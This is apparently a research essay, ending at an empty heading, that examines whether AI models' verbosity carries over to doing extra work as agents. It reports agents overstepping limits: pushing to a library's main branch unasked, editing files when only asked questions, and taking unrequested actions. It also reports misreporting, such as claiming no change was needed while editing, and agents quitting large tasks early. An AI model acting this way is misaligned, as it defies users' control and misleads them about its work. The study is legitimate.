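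With neutral instructions, six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families each made between 2,100 and 4,400 tool calls on 2,250 single-step tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, about two per task. Some of those calls were probably useful, since the models solved only 69% of easy tasks on average when they had no tools. But the answers are single numbers, short strings or lists, so models can evidently overuse tools even on tasks that need only short answers.

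Sun and colleagues then required the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. The model wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call, and its tool calls dropped almost to zero. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B failed in the same way, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

The Qwen models did not collapse like this. The researchers also combined the reasoning requirement with an instruction to use tools sparingly, which makes it possible to separate the effect of each on tasks of medium difficulty:

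| Model | Fewer calls per task when told to use tools sparingly | Fewer calls per task when also told to reason first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.41 | 1.87 | 1.46 |

Both columns of reductions are relative to the neutral prompt without reasoning. Writing out the reasoning barely changed the number of calls for the two Qwen models, but it removed nearly all of them for Llama.

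Llama's failure seems to be a problem of format rather than restraint. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's activations from just before it began its answer, to predict whether the task required a tool. For Llama-3.3-70B, the classifier scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore contained information about whether a tool was needed, and the model's text expressed an intention to act, but the harness runs only correctly formatted calls. Counting only completed calls would have made the wordier version look more restrained. Researchers testing for carry-over should therefore count attempted and promised calls as well as completed ones.

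Milder forms of the failure persist in current models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that, late in a long session, the model occasionally announces a command and ends its turn without running it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes similar behaviour on complex unattended work, along with requests for permission to take steps the user had already asked for. Both models also sometimes do things nobody requested. A single average of how much a model acts would hide both problems, because the skipped steps would offset the unnecessary ones.

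### Anthropic's descriptions of successive models

Anthropic publishes a prompting guide for most of its new models, covering the behaviours that developers most often need to adjust. The table uses these guides to make a rough comparison of how much each model writes and how much it acts. A score of +1 means more than earlier models or more than the task needs, −1 means less, and 0 means a match to the task or no clear tendency.

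| Claude model | Text for the user | Tools and helper agents | Task scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | More concise than earlier models; may skip summaries after tool calls (−1) | Runs many calls in parallel; delegates without being asked (+1) | May only suggest changes unless told to make them (−1) |
| Opus 4.8 | Length depends on how complex the task seems (0) | Favours reasoning over tools; starts fewer helper agents (−1) | Keeps to the request at low and medium effort (0) |
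| Sonnet 5 | Length depends on how complex the task is (0) | Uses tools and checks its work more readily than Sonnet 4.6 (+1) | Keeps to the request at low and medium effort (0) |
| Fable 5 | Can elaborate beyond what the task needs (+1) | Starts parallel helper agents more readily than earlier models (+1) | May tidy code at higher effort; occasionally takes unrequested actions (+1) |
| Opus 5 | Longer replies than earlier Opus models (+1) | Checks its work unprompted; delegates more readily (+1) | Can add steps that nobody requested (+1) |
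| Fable 5.1 | Fewer updates than Fable 5 during long runs (−1) | Searches less than Fable 5 at low effort (0) | May fix nearby code, extend features or add too many test files (+1) |

Opus 5 is the strongest case for a link. Anthropic reports that, besides producing longer replies and files, it tends to announce what it is about to do and often writes longer messages during agent work than earlier models did. It also corrects its earlier statements more often, including slips that make no difference to the user. It checks its work so readily that leftover instructions to verify results cause redundant checks, and deleting those instructions saves tokens without reducing quality. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Anthropic gave unproductive checking and over-engineering as reasons the model is weaker than Fable in biology.

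Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, adjusted the length of its responses to the task, preferred reasoning to tools and started few helper agents. Almost all of these behaviors therefore changed in the same direction between the two releases. However, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* calls the new model "thoughtful and proactive". If the developers wanted a more proactive model, they may have trained it to check its work, delegate and report progress, and a learned preference for length may have played no part.

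The other models fit this pattern less well. Anthropic describes the length of responses from Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 in nearly the same words, but Opus 4.8 leans away from using tools, while Sonnet 5 leans towards it. Anthropic describes Sonnet 4.5 as terse but particularly aggressive about running several operations at once. It also says Opus 4.6 has a strong tendency to start helper agents, even where a direct text search would be faster.

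Fable 5.1 is the clearest recent case of an agent that reports less but changes more. During long runs, users may see nothing from it for minutes at a time, or get a closing message that covers only the last step. But when asked for an open-ended feature, it may also repair nearby code, extend behaviour that the task didn't mention or commit more test files than the change needs. A simple tendency to produce more of everything would not lead to this combination. Anthropic also says that an instruction to leave out extras substantially reduced the additions with no measurable change in task success, so the agent's success did not depend on the extra work.

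In the table, text scores correlate with tool use at 0.27 and with task scope at 0.55. Neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% level, which with only six models requires a correlation above about 0.81. But changing Fable 5.1's scope score to 0 would be enough to raise the correlation between text and scope to 0.89, which would be significant. These scores are a crude reading of advice to customers, and they can't support a conclusion in either direction.

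The guides have other limits as data. Each compares a model with a different predecessor, so "more readily" has a different baseline in each row. They mostly cover behaviour that needs correcting, which may be why only one model has a −1 for tool use. The text column also combines several kinds of text, and Fable 5.1's silence during a run doesn't show how long its chat answers are.

Anthropic's overview lists progress updates and effort calibration among the differences between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5, but not reply length, delegation or task scope. It also describes Opus 5 as the exception to a trend towards shorter replies, which suggests that Opus 5.5 writes less. If verbosity carries over to action, the model that writes less should also widen tasks less often, so comparing how often the two models widen tasks would be a useful but weak test.

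### Capability, effort and the harness

Better data would need to account for model capability, effort and harness, which all influence both text and action.

A weak agent may take more steps because its early attempts fail, and write more to explain those failures. A strong agent may need fewer steps on the same task but get much longer tasks from its users. Fable 5, for example, can work on its own for hours. Capability could therefore raise or lower the correlation. Comparing models only on tasks that all of them complete would reduce this problem. Counting only unneeded work, as Goel and colleagues did with code blocks, would reduce it further.

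Effort is harder to account for. Many models now have an effort setting, and *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* explains that in Opus 4.5 this one setting controls the tokens used for replies, tool calls and reasoning. Runs at different settings could therefore show a strong correlation between how much a model writes and how much it acts, even if training had never linked the two.

If researchers can measure effort, they can estimate how much of the correlation it explains. Let *r*(T, A) be the correlation between text and action, and *r*(T, E) and *r*(A, E) their correlations with effort. Assuming the relations are roughly linear, the correlation that remains after accounting for effort is

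(*r*(T, A) − *r*(T, E) × *r*(A, E)) / √((1 − *r*(T, E)²) × (1 − *r*(A, E)²))

Suppose the amount a model writes and the amount it acts each correlate with effort at 0.7. Effort alone would then produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 between them. If the observed correlation were 0.60, controlling for effort would reduce it to about 0.22, so the raw figure would overstate the evidence for carry-over.

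However, raising the effort setting doesn't always move text and action in the same direction. Anthropic says that at higher settings, Fable 5 both elaborates more and is more likely to tidy code unasked. In Fable 5.1, higher effort makes the lack of progress updates more pronounced and low effort makes the model search less, so raising the setting tends to produce less visible text and more searching. If a dataset mixed these models and settings, whether text and action correlated positively or negatively could depend on which model contributed the most runs.

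Using the same effort setting for every model doesn't solve this, because "high" doesn't mean the same amount of work in each. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 at medium effort is about as intelligent as Sonnet 4.6 at high, and advises developers comparing the two to match them by how long the models think. That is reasonable for two models from one family, but less convincing for models from different companies, some of which hide their models' reasoning.

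The harness affects how much text is counted. Fable 5.1 writes short notes on its progress between tool calls, but by default the developer receives them as empty blocks, so a harness that doesn't request them would record less text than the model wrote. The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, also affects counts. Sonnet 5's new tokenizer produces about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6's for the same text. A researcher who counted tokens could mistake this for a 30% increase in wordiness, so words or characters are a safer measure.

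Retries can also inflate the number of tool calls. *Better Models Worse Tools* reports that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes produce malformed calls with one tool format, while older Claude models did not. If a harness prompts the agent to retry after each error, the newer models will make more calls without being any more inclined to act. Running every model in at least two harnesses would show whether its ranking depends on the harness.

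The study would also need many models. With 30 independent models, researchers could detect a correlation of about 0.36 or more, and with 80, the number in Zhao and colleagues' set, they could detect one of about 0.22 or more. Models from the same developer aren't independent, so the effective sample would be smaller. A sensible analysis would compare models within each developer's range as well as across all of them. If the correlation between wordiness and needless actions appeared only when researchers pooled the developers, the cause could be that companies want different things from an agent.

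## Whether changing the length of text changes the amount of action

An experiment could change only how much a model writes, then count the actions it takes as an agent. This would show whether writing more causes a model to do more, which comparisons of finished models can't show. No published experiment does all of this, but in one that comes close, an agent took fewer steps after training that shortened its answers to problems it solved without tools.

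### The clean test

The clean test refines the one proposed earlier, which takes a model that has had no preference training and trains copies of it only on chat data. Researchers would collect several thousand chat questions, each with a concise answer and a padded one that careful graders rate as equally good. They would then train three copies on the same pairs with different labels. The labels would always favor the padded answer for the first copy, be set by coin toss for the second, and always favor the concise answer for the third.

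The researchers would then run the copies as agents and count tool calls, distinct files read or changed, unneeded code blocks (by Goel and colleagues' method) and out-of-scope actions (by Qu and colleagues' definition).

Suppose the training works, and the closing messages average 240, 120 and 60 words. The invented numbers below show how many needless tool calls per task each view would then predict:

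| | Length rewarded | Length ignored | Length penalized | Calls added by an ordinary judge in later agent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | 6 | 4 | 3 | No prediction |
| Shared cause | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Separate habits | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Text replaces action | 3 | 4 | 6 | No prediction |

The last column repeats the comparison of judges proposed earlier, this time between an ordinary judge and one that neither rewards nor penalizes extra steps, to distinguish a shared cause from separate habits.

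The last row is a possibility that none of the three main positions covers. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) describes some agents that think briefly and call tools often, and others that think longer and make fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeed. If shorter text also meant less thinking, a length penalty could make an agent call tools more often. The researchers should therefore record reasoning length and message length separately.

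The copy trained without regard to length is the most important control. Any further training can change how an agent behaves, so comparing a model trained to write shorter text only with its starting point would mix the effect of length with the effect of further training. Another useful control is a copy trained directly to make fewer calls. If that copy doesn't make fewer calls either, the tasks left no room for a reduction, and a null result for the other copies would be little evidence that text length doesn't affect action.

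The method of shortening matters too. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on maths under a token cap got better at answering within the cap, but no longer benefited when they were later given more tokens. Fine-tuning on solutions that the researchers had cut off had the same effect, whereas fine-tuning on naturally short solutions did not. Two models can therefore both learn to write less but learn different things about when to stop working, so the clean test should use answers that are concise and complete.

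It should also repeat each training run several times. When Zavidnyi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the random seed, its average answer on competition maths ranged from 5,640 to 6,950 tokens. Out-of-scope actions may be rare, which would make differences in their frequency hard to detect. If one copy took such actions in 2% of test runs and another in 3%, researchers would need about 3,800 test runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

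### Shorter reasoning and fewer rounds

The experiment that comes closest to testing this is in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026). They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a large open model, on maths, coding and logic problems without tools, and rewarded correct answers. When every attempt at a problem was correct, they also penalized attempts longer than the median. The penalty rose linearly from zero at the median length to one point for the longest attempt. If the median were 10,000 tokens and the longest attempt 20,000, an attempt of 15,000 would lose half a point. The length included the reasoning and the final answer.

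After 80 steps of this training, the researchers ran the model as a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified with its thinking mode off. It averaged 96 rounds of acting and reading the result, down 13% from 110. Its success rate fell from 73.4% to 72.3%, a difference of five or six of the 500 tasks, so most of the rounds it dropped seem to have been unnecessary.

Of the three main positions, only carry-over predicts this result. The model could already work as an agent, so the training appears to have changed an established habit. This is the best evidence so far for the general idea that a tendency learned in text can change how much an agent does.

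Li and colleagues' experiment falls short of the clean test mainly because it compared the trained model with its starting checkpoint rather than with a copy trained on the same problems without a length penalty. Kong and colleagues found that training a small model to solve maths problems in text sharply reduced its use of a Python tool, although nothing in that training targeted length. Eighty training steps without tools might likewise have made MiMo-V2-Flash less likely to act, even without a length penalty. Li and colleagues also report only one training run, and results varied enough between Zavidnyi and colleagues' seeds that a 13% change in one run could partly be chance.

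Rounds are also an imperfect measure of action, because an agent can make several tool calls in one round. In *DeepPlanning* (2026), a benchmark of long planning tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 took 26% fewer turns per task with thinking switched on (12.5 instead of 16.9), mostly because it made more tool calls in each turn. Its total calls fell by only 8%, from 79.5 to 72.9. Li and colleagues don't report how many tool calls their agent made, how many files it touched, how many of its edits were unneeded or how often it went beyond the request.

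The kind of text also matters, because this penalty mostly shortened reasoning on problems the model had already mastered, rather than the padded prose that graders reward. A model trained this way could learn to stop checking once it has a reliable answer, and that rule would also apply to an agent about to run the same tests a fourth time. Training it to leave the last two paragraphs off an explanation might not teach it a similar rule. The result is therefore stronger evidence that changes in a model's effort on a problem carry over to action than that changes in the length of its messages to the user do.

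In a second experiment, Li and colleagues applied the same penalty to coding-agent runs with thinking switched on. The average run fell from 105,000 tokens to 34,200 and from 96 rounds to 46, while success fell from 72.1% to 70.3%. They penalized response length rather than the number of calls or rounds, but an agent that takes fewer rounds also writes less, so the penalty still rewarded taking fewer rounds. Tokens per round also fell by about a third, from roughly 1,090 to 740.

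Outside agent tasks, the same model's answers became 25% shorter on competition maths, 24% shorter on coding problems and 44% shorter on science questions, while its accuracy changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points. The model had learned to be economical partly through action, and that economy extended to its text. This is the reverse of carry-over from text to action, but it suggests that one tendency can govern how much work a model does in both settings. The experiment also had no control trained without the penalty.

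### When the steps stayed the same

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, got a different result with a similar method. They also trained models on maths, and shortened text by cutting off unusually long attempts at problems that the model solved every time. An attempt counted as unusually long if it was more than three standard deviations above the average length for that problem. A 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 2024 AIME problems shrank from an average of 13,088 tokens to 4,903, while its accuracy rose from 55.1% to 62.6%. On BFCL v3, a tool-use benchmark, responses also became shorter, but the average number of steps stayed about the same.

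The original model took only about three steps per task on that benchmark, compared with 110 rounds for Li and colleagues' agent. A 13% cut would remove 0.4 of a step, which could still show up in an average over many tasks. But if the tasks needed all three steps, the model had none to cut. The two results are compatible if a tendency to do less affects only long, open-ended work, where an agent has many chances to stop. They are also compatible with no carry-over, if practice without tools caused the fall in rounds. A control copy in Li and colleagues' experiment would distinguish between these explanations.

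Training a model to write less on one subject carries over much more reliably to its writing on other subjects. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained their Qwen model on maths with a cap of 8,000 tokens, then tested it on other subjects with a limit of 64,000. Its average answer fell from 11,150 tokens to 4,560 on graduate-level science questions and from 38,320 to 8,310 on coding problems. Accuracy fell by only 2.2 and 1.0 percentage points, respectively. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) also reports shorter answers outside maths after training only on maths, with little loss of accuracy.

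Wu and colleagues offer an explanation for this kind of spread. Models in their study wrote more and more on problems they could already solve, even though those problems gave the training algorithm nothing to reinforce. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often open a new stretch of reasoning, became more frequent on easy and hard problems alike. The researchers think learning to use these words on hard problems made the model use them everywhere. An agent that reasons between tool calls would probably do the same, but the text results don't show whether an extra "wait" leads to another tool call or only to another paragraph.

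Shortening can also remove useful work. On competition maths, Zavidnyi and colleagues' capped model scored 42.4 percentage points above the original when both had 8,000 tokens, but 24.6 points below it when both had 64,000. An agent that cuts its work short in a similar way might skip a test that would have caught its mistake. A fall in tool calls is therefore evidence of less expansive action only if the agent still completes its tasks. *HMPO* (2026), which introduces another way to shorten reasoning, reports only a preliminary look at agent tasks and similarly warns that a length suited to a single answer may be too short for a plan involving tools.

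### A penalty on text and action together

Commercial developers have good reasons to make agents both brief and quick, and one of them has published how it does so. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent that the company trained from Kimi K2.5, an open model. During reinforcement learning, Cursor subtracted this penalty from the score of each run:

C(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

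Here *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve, and *x* is a weighted sum of six quantities: thinking tokens, tokens in tool calls, tokens in the tools' output, tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns.

The penalty always rises with *x*, but at a decreasing rate of (1 + *kx*)^(−*q*). For example, if *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5 (invented settings) and only tool calls count, at one unit each, the fourth call in a run adds about 0.47 points to the penalty and the hundredth adds about 0.10. Cursor chose this shape so that the agent would handle easy requests quickly but still work at length on hard ones. Cursor reports that the agent learned efficient habits, such as making several tool calls at once.

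An agent trained this way should write less and do less whichever of the three main positions is right, so a fall in both wouldn't show that one caused the other. Setting the weights on calls and turns to zero wouldn't fully solve this, because every turn also adds thinking and tool tokens. Cursor could instead train one copy of the agent with a length penalty only on the final message, which the agent writes once, after the work, and another copy with no length penalty. If the first copy also made fewer tool calls than the second, that would be good evidence of carry-over.

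The penalty also does little to limit the breadth of a change. An agent can rewrite a module in one call and be penalized only for the tokens it writes. Because later units add less to the penalty, an unrequested feature is penalized least at the end of a long run, when a user is perhaps least likely to notice it. Cursor separately rewards succinct code, so the final agent may not behave this way.

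Cursor also noticed during training that the agent began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments. Cursor doesn't explain why in its report. The agent may have moved its reasoning to a place where length was penalized less, much as a length correction in chat can push a model towards other biases. A researcher who counted only thinking tokens and messages would then record a terser agent, even though its patches contained more text than before. The clean test should count comments separately from prose and working code.

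### Stopping early and carrying on

If length penalties do affect how much agents act, they might also make agents stop too soon. Some users of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 report that on large tasks the agent skips parts of the work, or stops even though it has checked a stopping condition and found it unmet, and gives a poor reason. A penalty on length, time or cost could teach an agent to stop sooner than users want. Training tasks tend to be shorter than the ones users set, and graders may find the last improvements hard to measure, so extra work in training might often have raised the score by less than the penalty.

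Other causes would produce much the same behaviour. Training may have taught the agent to finish before its context window fills up. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before that point, and Opus 4.6, which can have a context of a million tokens, did so less. Developers may have trained the agents not to get stuck in loops, which could also discourage legitimate persistence. If training checked only part of each task, an agent could skip the rest without penalty. A simpler possibility is that one mistaken decision to stop ends the whole run, whereas a mistaken decision to do more usually just adds a step. An agent that made both errors equally often would still seem biased towards stopping.

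Users of the same two models also describe the opposite. In one case, Opus 4.6 began launching a job that the user had offered to run, and in another it treated the user's goodbye as permission to start work it had proposed. An agent that appeared to be Opus 4.5 copied a software library that lacked a feature, pushed a change to the library's main branch and reinstalled it, all without asking. One suggested explanation is that developers overcorrected when training against early agents' tendency to give up.

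Outsiders don't know what penalties Anthropic used, but the anecdotes count against the idea that a single setting controls how much an agent does. A length penalty could make an agent give up partway through a long migration without making it less likely to run unauthorised commands. The clean test should therefore include both long tasks that need persistence and short tasks that invite overreach, and report their results separately.

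### Training for smaller edits

Researchers can also test the reverse, by training a model to change less and checking whether it also writes less. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) did the training in *When Models Edit Too Much*, but not the check. They planted small bugs in working Python functions, so they knew the smallest fix for each. In one example, changing one line would have fixed the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 lines of input checks and other processing. Both fixes passed the same tests.

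The researchers measured excess editing as the share of a function's tokens that the model changed, minus the share that fixing the planted bug required. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning. A repair that passed the tests scored 0.1 minus its excess, and a failed one scored −0.2. A working repair with an excess of 0.35 therefore scored −0.25, lower than a failed repair.

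On 20 kinds of bug that the model hadn't seen in training, it fixed 78.2% of the functions, and its working repairs had an average excess of 0.050. A copy rewarded only for correct repairs fixed 73.5%, with an average excess of 0.189. The two copies differed only in the reward, a comparison missing from Li and colleagues' experiment. A model fine-tuned on examples of minimal repairs fixed 93.2% of functions with familiar kinds of bug but only 45.8% with new kinds.

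The tendency to make small edits also carried over to another programming language. On real bugs in Java programs, the trained 4-billion-parameter model changed an average of 35.3 tokens, compared with 51.9 before training. It fixed only 7% of the bugs, about as many as before. Its score on general coding problems barely changed, from 32.6% to 33.2%. A 14-billion-parameter version showed a smaller reduction in edit size, from 40.3 tokens to 34.5.

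So training on one set of small repairs can make a model's edits narrower in quite different code. It is unknown whether the rest of the model's output changed, because Zhu and colleagues compared only the bodies of functions, with comments removed, and the model had no tools to use. They also achieved nearly the same reduction by training a small add-on to the model's weights, and they describe minimal editing as a stylistic preference. If this style were confined to code, that would give some support to the separate-habits view. A simple test would be to give the trained and untrained models a few hundred ordinary chat questions and compare the length of their answers.

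### Instructions and settings

Users can change how much a model writes and does through instructions alone, without any training. In Anthropic's advice to developers, *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, Martin (2026) says that instructions such as "Be maximally thorough" can make recent Claude models wordier and lead to extra tool calls. In a customer-support test with Opus 5, that instruction led to dozens of unneeded searches of the company's knowledge base, and an instruction to verify everything twice made the agent look up the order again for every refund. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* warns that such instructions can also lead to extra tool calls, a problem Cursor had with GPT-5, and suggests giving the model a fixed budget of calls.

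A joint increase in text and action doesn't establish a single learned bias, because one instruction can ask for both. A user who asks an agent to be thorough about the `parse_date` bug plausibly wants more tests and a fuller explanation. Any agent that understands the request should provide both, even if its habits of writing and acting are unrelated.

A more revealing instruction would affect only the text. For example, asking for the closing message in both English and French would roughly double its length without giving the agent anything more to find out, whereas a detailed explanation might require it to read more files. If the number of tool calls still rose, longer text would seem to encourage action, at least within a run. If it didn't, the instruction "be thorough" probably increases tool calls through its meaning, not through the length of the reply. Neither result would show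 what preference training had done to the model.

Instructions can also target action alone. Zhu and colleagues added a request to keep as much of the original code as possible and tested it in 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Excess editing fell in all 50, from an average of 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. So a good deal of over-editing reflects how models interpret a request to fix something when it has no further instructions, and a user can correct this by adding a sentence.

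The settings developers provide separate the two habits more explicitly. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* describes one setting for verbosity, which affects output length, and another for reasoning effort. OpenAI says that changing the verbosity setting leaves the model's approach to reasoning mostly the same. The guide also offers separate sample instructions for limiting the length of replies and for preventing unrequested features. According to the guide, GPT-5.2 is generally less wordy than its predecessors but takes more tool actions than GPT-5.1 in interactive work.

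A setting for text can also change the content of an edit. At medium and high verbosity, GPT-5.2 writes longer, more structured code with explanations inside it. Anthropic's effort setting is broader and covers replies, tool calls and reasoning. Martin explains that at low effort, Claude may answer from the first search result instead of the third. On SWE-bench Verified, an automated tool cut costs by about 24% by lowering the effort to medium and limiting the agent's output to a few concise sentences. It made both changes at once, so it's unclear from the saving whether asking for concise output reduced the number of tool calls.

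Anyone with access to GPT-5.2 could make that comparison more carefully by fixing the reasoning effort, varying only the verbosity setting, and counting the agent's tool calls, files touched and unneeded edits. If all three rose at high verbosity, that would suggest that writing more and doing more are still linked in the model. No change would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI may have trained the model to behave the same at every verbosity setting, which could hide a link created by earlier preference training.

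## Whether out-of-scope actions behave like verbosity

Where agents do extra work can also help explain why they do it. If an agent overdoes its tasks for the same reason that a chatbot pads its answers, extra work should appear in most of what it produces, even when the user has made the request clear. If the agent instead misjudges what the task needs or what the user allows, the extra work should be concentrated where those things are unclear, and should shrink once someone spells them out.

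### Extra edits within a task

Goel and colleagues found that the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. The ratio falls to 1.09 without test files and to 0.86 for working code alone, meaning the median model changed less working code than the developer did. If the extra lines reflected a general bias toward verbosity, the working code should have been longer too.

The extra tests were often useful, so they made patches better as well as longer. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code from 271 tasks, then ran the tests the agents had added. These caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files. They also caught 23% of the bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed.

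Agents' behavior after succeeding looks more like padding. In 4,860 runs, all of the agent's own tests passed at some point, and in 62% of those runs it kept editing. Among 2,939 such runs where the patch already solved the task, only 7% changed the working code afterwards. Half changed only tests, documentation or settings, and in the other 43% the later edits cancelled out. An edit that the agent later undid may still have been a useful check, such as breaking the code on purpose to see whether a test fails.

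The measured share of unneeded code depends on the method. Removing one block at a time can overcount or undercount it. If an agent adds two checks for an empty string, removing either one causes no test to fail, so both count as unneeded even though one is essential. If it adds an unrequested helper function and a line that calls it, removing the function breaks the call, so the function counts as needed. A successful patch with only one block of code automatically scores as 100% needed, and half of the developers' patches have only one block.

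The stricter check, which put agents 4.5 points behind developers, has a different weakness because it judges both against the developer's version. A language model wrote short scripts that call the changed code, and the researchers ran them on the full patch, the patch without the block being tested, and the developer's version. A developer's block therefore counts as needed whenever removing it has an effect the scripts can detect. The developers' share of needed code rose by 10.6 points to 97.0%, and the agents' by only 3.8 points to 92.5%. When Goel and colleagues instead counted every block that changed the program's behaviour as needed, the agents were 0.8 points ahead.

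The comparison with developers therefore can't show whether agents write too much code. A more useful figure comes from the 3,559 blocks of agent code that weren't needed to pass the tests and that the researchers could check with scripts. In 45% of them, the agent changed the program's behaviour in a way that the developer's version did not.

An advocate of carry-over can point to the tests and documentation, the parts of a patch most like extra paragraphs, and to the editing after success. On the shared-cause view, a grader is also likely to notice and reward those parts, although the study didn't involve graders. The unneeded code gives more support to the separate-habits view. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code blocks while constructing their solution and only 4% while exploring or debugging, so most of these blocks were not left over from investigation. When Goel and colleagues showed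 models their own patches, or those of a closely related model, and asked them to justify every block, the models gave up only 36% of the unneeded code. That suggests they misjudged what the fix needed, although a model that prefers more code would presumably also judge more of it justified.

The type of task also matters. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks that mostly ask for new features, 58% of the extra edits were working code. Models that solved more of these tasks tended to have a smaller share of necessary code (rank correlation −0.59). On SWE-bench Verified there was almost no relation. Feature requests leave more room for interpretation than bug reports, so this difference would appear if models misjudged what was needed. It could also appear if models tended to elaborate, because feature requests would give them more opportunity to do so.

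### Repeated requests to refactor

In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task with no natural end. They asked five models to refactor 60 already clean Java programs ten times in a row, that is, to improve the structure of the code without changing what it does. Another model played the user and was instructed never to say what to change or why.

The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the 50 smallest programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first declined to make edits after about three turns on average, while the three GPT models kept editing until almost the tenth turn. By the tenth turn, the models had changed between 8 and 31 times as many lines as the original program contained. Most of the improvement, by standard measures of complexity and maintainability, came in the first turn.

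Jiang and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, meaning that the agent tries to please the user at the expense of the work. The behavior is weak evidence that agents prefer to do more, because the user asked for every round of edits. The researchers deliberately made the user demanding, and an agent that obeys a tenth identical request may assume that the user has a reason for repeating it. When agents declined, they asked for a concrete goal 61% of the time, which is consistent with being unsure what the user wanted.

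Compliance doesn't explain why every model added far more code than it removed, though, since an agent can also refactor by removing code. On the small programs, Opus 4.8 added an average of 42 classes, methods and similar elements and deleted 7. GPT-5.5 moved code into new functions or classes about 27 times as often as it did the reverse. This pattern fits a bias toward adding code better than it fits compliance alone. But the programs were already compact, so there was more to split up than to merge, and Adams and colleagues found that people also tend to overlook solutions that remove something.

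Asking ten times for *shorter* code instead would help separate the two explanations. A compliant agent would keep cutting, perhaps until something broke, while an agent biased toward adding code would stop cutting early or start adding again.

In the study's most striking but least secure result, Opus 4.8 reportedly edited the code on the larger programs in 72% of the turns in which it said no change was needed. The researchers found those statements with a keyword search and checked the search by seeing whether the agent had left the code unchanged. Across all models, the agent had edited the code in 28% of the flagged turns, but that could mean either that the search had flagged the turn by mistake or that the agent had contradicted itself. An agent that said most of the code was clean and then fixed the rest would also have counted as contradicting itself.

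### Questions that agents treat as requests

Lim and Neo tested whether agents change files when the user only asks questions. They took 100 real coding sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cut each one partway through, and had a language model play the user for up to three more exchanges. Its questions included how to deploy the application and why some code was slow. The model that played the user also judged whether the agent had edited, created or deleted any file while answering. Kimi K3 did so in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

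In one session, the user asked why the agent had chosen a silent fallback instead of stopping the run, and whether that would create a duplicate task. Kimi K3 agreed with both criticisms, edited three files, and made a further change the user hadn't requested. When DeepSeek was asked whether something was feasible, it responded by building it.

These are clear cases of a widened task, which we would expect if agents had a habit like verbosity. Chatbots also tend to write a lot in response to vague requests instead of asking what the user wants. But at least some of the agents' reasoning suggests that they misread the user's intent. In a session about Docker builds, Kimi K3 identified the user's message as a question, but reasoned that it "might be inviting a solution" and edited the file. That guess was plausible, because Lim and Neo used only sessions in which the agent had written all of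 the code, and a user who leaves the editing to an agent may well mean "why is this slow?" as a request to speed it up.

The judge's definition is also strict. A person who checked ten of the runs without seeing the verdicts disagreed with the judge on three. In each, the agent had changed only comments, Markdown text or a context document, and the person hadn't counted that as an edit. When the ten runs are weighted to represent all 300, the person would have accepted only 55% of those that the judge flagged. A looser definition might therefore roughly halve the rates, although ten runs are too few for a good estimate. The disputed edits are a kind of unrequested prose, so they are closer to verbosity than changes to the program are.

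All three models had standing instructions to keep replies concise and to make the smallest change that would complete the task. Lim and Neo did not measure the length of the replies, but their transcripts could show whether Kimi K3 was also the worst at following the instruction to be concise.

Lim and Neo report that Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi K3, speculates that training on long tasks causes the model's "excessive proactiveness" when it meets minor problems or unclear intent. An agent that must finish a long job alone has to resolve many ambiguities without asking, and it could carry that habit into conversations where the user is available. Because this cause is unrelated to prose, it would support the separate-habits view if Moonshot's speculation is correct.

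Goel and colleagues also measured unneeded code in patches from Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Kimi K3 was five times as likely as Terra to edit files when asked a question, but the difference in unneeded code was smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, 10.3% of the code blocks in Kimi K3's patches were unneeded, compared with 7.2% for Terra. On DeepSWE, the figures were 17.8% and 16.0%. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but these results suggest that an agent can be quick to widen a task without overbuilding its fixes to the same degree.

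Lim and Neo also rated overeagerness from 1 to 10 in three scenarios. Each model's average was 0.47 to 0.67 points higher in its worst scenario than in its best, while models in the same scenario never differed by more than 0.43. The order of the models is more informative than the size of the scenario effect, because researchers can make a scenario as provocative as they like. In the other two scenarios, which tested whether agents respected restrictions, a different model overstepped most often each time. If each model had a general level of excess, the same one should have led in all three. An explicit written rule also sharply reduced violations in the one restriction scenario where Lim and Neo tried it.

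### Unauthorised shortcuts

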